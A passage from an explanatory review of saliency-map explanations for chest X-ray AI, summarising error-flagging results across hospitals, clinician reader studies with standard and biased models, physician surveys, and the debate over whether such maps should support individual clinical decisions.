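Enrichment only indicates which finding the flag is for, yet it looks like an excellent signal at Hospital A and a misleading one at Hospital B. The real data fit this explanation. When Chapagai and colleagues examined each finding separately, enrichment's median AUC for the DenseNet-121 was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. Across all sites, enrichment beat chance for 3 of 20 combinations of finding and site, and confidence did for 14.

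A clinician who learns from experience which heatmaps to trust could make the same mistake. If they had noticed at Hospital A that predictions with concentrated heatmaps tend to be right, they would be misled after moving to Hospital B.

### Missed findings

Maps of negative predictions were more informative. When the DenseNet-121 missed a finding, its map tended to be more concentrated on the chest than when the finding was truly absent. Using high enrichment to flag errors gave AUCs of 0.65 at NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as cases in which the evidence was strong but fell just below the threshold.

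In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, the AI gave one cancer a probability of only 0.087, but its saliency map overlapped the lesion in one of the views. About 63% of the human readers identified the cancer. A radiologist who opened the map despite the low score might have looked again at the lesion.

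Confidence already identifies most near misses, because their scores lie close to the threshold. With the formula fitted at NIH, enrichment added at most 0.008 to the AUC for missed findings. With the formula refitted locally, it added 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. Enrichment therefore held some extra information, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to use it. Chapagai and colleagues think those cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds. In the earlier example of oedema at Stanford, the thresholds caused far more errors than any heatmap could have corrected.

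Enrichment is only one way to summarize a map, and another, such as the disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, might detect errors better. A radiologist looking at the map itself might also notice that a highlight for pneumonia lies on a healthy part of the lung, which enrichment can't capture. The study did not test readers, so its results don't show how well people would detect errors using the same maps.

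### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

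Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could have done slight harm or recovered more than half the loss. They are unlikely to protect clinicians fully.

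The maps in this experiment did reveal the bias. They highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw highlighted bones next to a diagnosis of pneumonia had reason for suspicion, but would still have had to work out that the model was using a sign of age. Many may have seen the highlight without drawing that conclusion, and more faithful maps would not solve this problem.

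### Boxes that no model produced

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight cases with advice that supposedly came from an AI assistant. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Half of the design used local explanations, which drew boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

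| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in both groups, with no statistically significant difference between them. The experiment had few cases with wrong advice and no group without explanations, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

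The participants shown boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", which they define as reliance without verification. The format did not significantly affect how useful participants found the advice, so they were apparently unaware of its influence.

Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples to imitate a good AI system. There was no model, so the boxes couldn't be faithful to any model's computation, but they still helped participants accept correct advice. This is good evidence that a region can help a reader simply by marking the right place.

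### Reader studies in which heatmaps helped

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues' *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions, which are often small and easy to overlook, in 50 chest X-rays from Stanford. Seven of the images contained a lesion. All the radiologists received a score from an AI model, and a randomly chosen group also received a heatmap.

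The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesions detected and the share of lesion-free X-rays correctly cleared. The figures below for lesion-free X-rays follow from balanced accuracy and the share of lesions detected.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| X-rays with a lesion, detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| X-rays without a lesion, cleared | 67.8% | 77.2% |
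| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms; the heatmaps did not help the radiologists find more lesions. False alarms probably fell because a heatmap let the radiologists check the suspicious spot and dismiss it, or showed that there was no such spot. They took about ten seconds per image with or without the maps.

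In the last row, radiologists with heatmaps overruled a smaller share of the AI's mistakes than radiologists without them. The AI was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it is no evidence that the heatmaps exposed errors. In a parallel experiment, factory workers inspecting circuit boards overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes with heatmaps and 86.4% without, though a missing component on a circuit board is much easier to verify by eye than a faint shadow on a lung.

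Heatmaps improved the overall result because the AI was usually right. Compared with the other group, a radiologist with heatmaps followed about 4.4 more of the 45 correct predictions and overruled about 0.3 fewer of the five wrong ones. The overall result would be less favourable with a model that makes more mistakes. About half to two thirds of Chapagai and colleagues' flags were wrong.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, deliberately used such a poor model. It had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. The 94 participants were radiographers, who take the X-rays, and radiography students. Each assessed three examinations before and after seeing Grad-CAM maps, and then received the AI's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The feedback improved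 accuracy in most conditions, but not when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays with an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, but this general suspicion was not enough to help them with the cases in which the AI had made a mistake.

Other positive results are harder to interpret. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM and read about 25% faster. But they assessed every scan first without the maps and then with them, so some of the improvement, and perhaps most of the time saved, could have come from seeing the same scans again.

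An experiment can show what a heatmap adds only if it also tests readers with the AI's prediction and no heatmap. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. This study was one of only eight in the review (15.7%) that were rated as having a low risk of bias.

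*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Less experienced clinicians may also be the least able to tell when a highlighted region is wrong.

### What physicians like and what helps them

Physicians say they want explanations. In a survey of 33 physicians and medical students by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, 88% agreed that it is important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. The participants rated eight kinds of explanation, and no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of the averages:

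| Explanation | Easy to understand | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heatmaps scored lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness. Participants also made the highest number of wrong diagnoses with heatmaps. This second result is uncertain because each kind of explanation came with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so the heatmap cases may have been harder. Across all explanations, participants accepted half of the incorrect AI diagnoses. Even with the favourite format, a box and a report, 32% of diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong.

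People's ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite work by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people considered explanations and how much the explanations influenced them. Trust is a poor substitute too. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, four of seven imaging studies found that explanations were associated with higher trust. But higher trust helps patients if the model is right and harms them if it is wrong, so clinicians need a way to tell whether a prediction is right.

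Software design might help clinicians notice wrong predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which users often accepted wrong AI suggestions unless the interface prompted them to review the case deliberately. For an X-ray, such an interface could ask the radiologist for a diagnosis before showing the prediction and the heatmap.

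### The dispute over clinical use

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that existing explainability methods can't support decisions about individual patients. They recommend thoroughly testing a model at its own hospital and elsewhere as a more direct way to achieve what people hope for from explanations. They also caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use. Babic and colleagues raised a related objection the same year, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. They call what users gain when a black box is explained afterwards "ersatz understanding", because users falsely believe they understand the model better.

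Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* quotes Rajpurkar, a saliency map researcher who worked on CheXlocalize, as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to Ghassemi and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They concede that the criticism is strongest for images, where a highlighted kidney doesn't prove that the model recognised a kidney. But in a table of patient data, each input has a clear meaning, so a clinician can judge whether a high glucose value is a sensible reason for a prediction.

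Cinà and colleagues nevertheless see a role for explanations. Clinicians already weigh conflicting evidence, such as a scan that suggests an infection and blood tests that don't, and an explanation could be one more piece of evidence. They point out that people misuse p-values too, and that the usual response is to train people better rather than give up significance tests.

The comparison with medical tests has a weakness. Clinicians can weigh a blood test sensibly because researchers have measured how often it is wrong. The study at three sites made a similar measurement for one property of heatmaps, and that property did little better than chance in most settings. Training clinicians might work better. Those who saw highlighted bones could perhaps have used that information if someone had taught them that bone density reveals age, but this still needs testing.

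Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) consider explanations added after a prediction a useful strategy for opaque models, but deny that they are a "silver bullet".

### Which uses need a faithful map

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between different uses of saliency maps. A map that helps a radiologist find a nodule, or shows a student where the disease is, has to mark the right place, even if the model's prediction didn't depend on that place. But a map that justifies a prediction has to show what the prediction depends on.

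| Use | Must the map be faithful? | Must it localise disease? |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing out a possible small lesion | No | Yes |
| Teaching a student where a finding is | No | Yes |
| Explaining why a patient's predicted risk is high | Yes | No |
| Looking for shortcuts across many X-rays | Yes, at least often enough to provide leads | No |
| Warning that one prediction is wrong | Not necessarily, but the map must differ between right and wrong predictions | Not necessarily |

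For the first two uses, developers can test a map against radiologists' outlines, though a detector trained to draw boxes may work better. The experiment with boxes drawn by radiologists suggests that the benefit can be large, but it also shows the danger that people accept a diagnosis faster when the marked region looks convincing. Software that only marks a region would avoid some of this danger by leaving the diagnosis to the reader.

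Users can also check only for errors they can see in the image. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, readers assessed AI predictions of how far a cancer had spread. Maps of image features helped them verify individual lesions, but not the reasoning from those lesions to the stage. Similarly, when a model forecasts deterioration, verifying an opacity doesn't verify the inference that the patient will need intensive care.

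A wrong heatmap does less harm in an audit than in a decision about a patient. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a clinical trial, and that clinicians could report suspicious cases for investigation. A developer who sees many highlights on a corner marker can remove the marker from the images and measure whether the predictions change. If the map was wrong, the developer has only run an unnecessary experiment. A doctor in an emergency department has no time for that experiment and has to act on the map as it is.

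Auditors can also compare groups of maps. The DenseNet-121's typical enrichment for an enlarged heart was 1.94 at NIH and 1.71 at Stanford. A hospital could treat such a change as a sign that its X-rays differ from the training images, but the change does not show whether the predictions have become less accurate. Pooling the findings would have hidden it, because the typical enrichment over all flags was almost the same at both hospitals. Averaging also can't reveal a cue, such as scanner noise, that is invisible in every single map.
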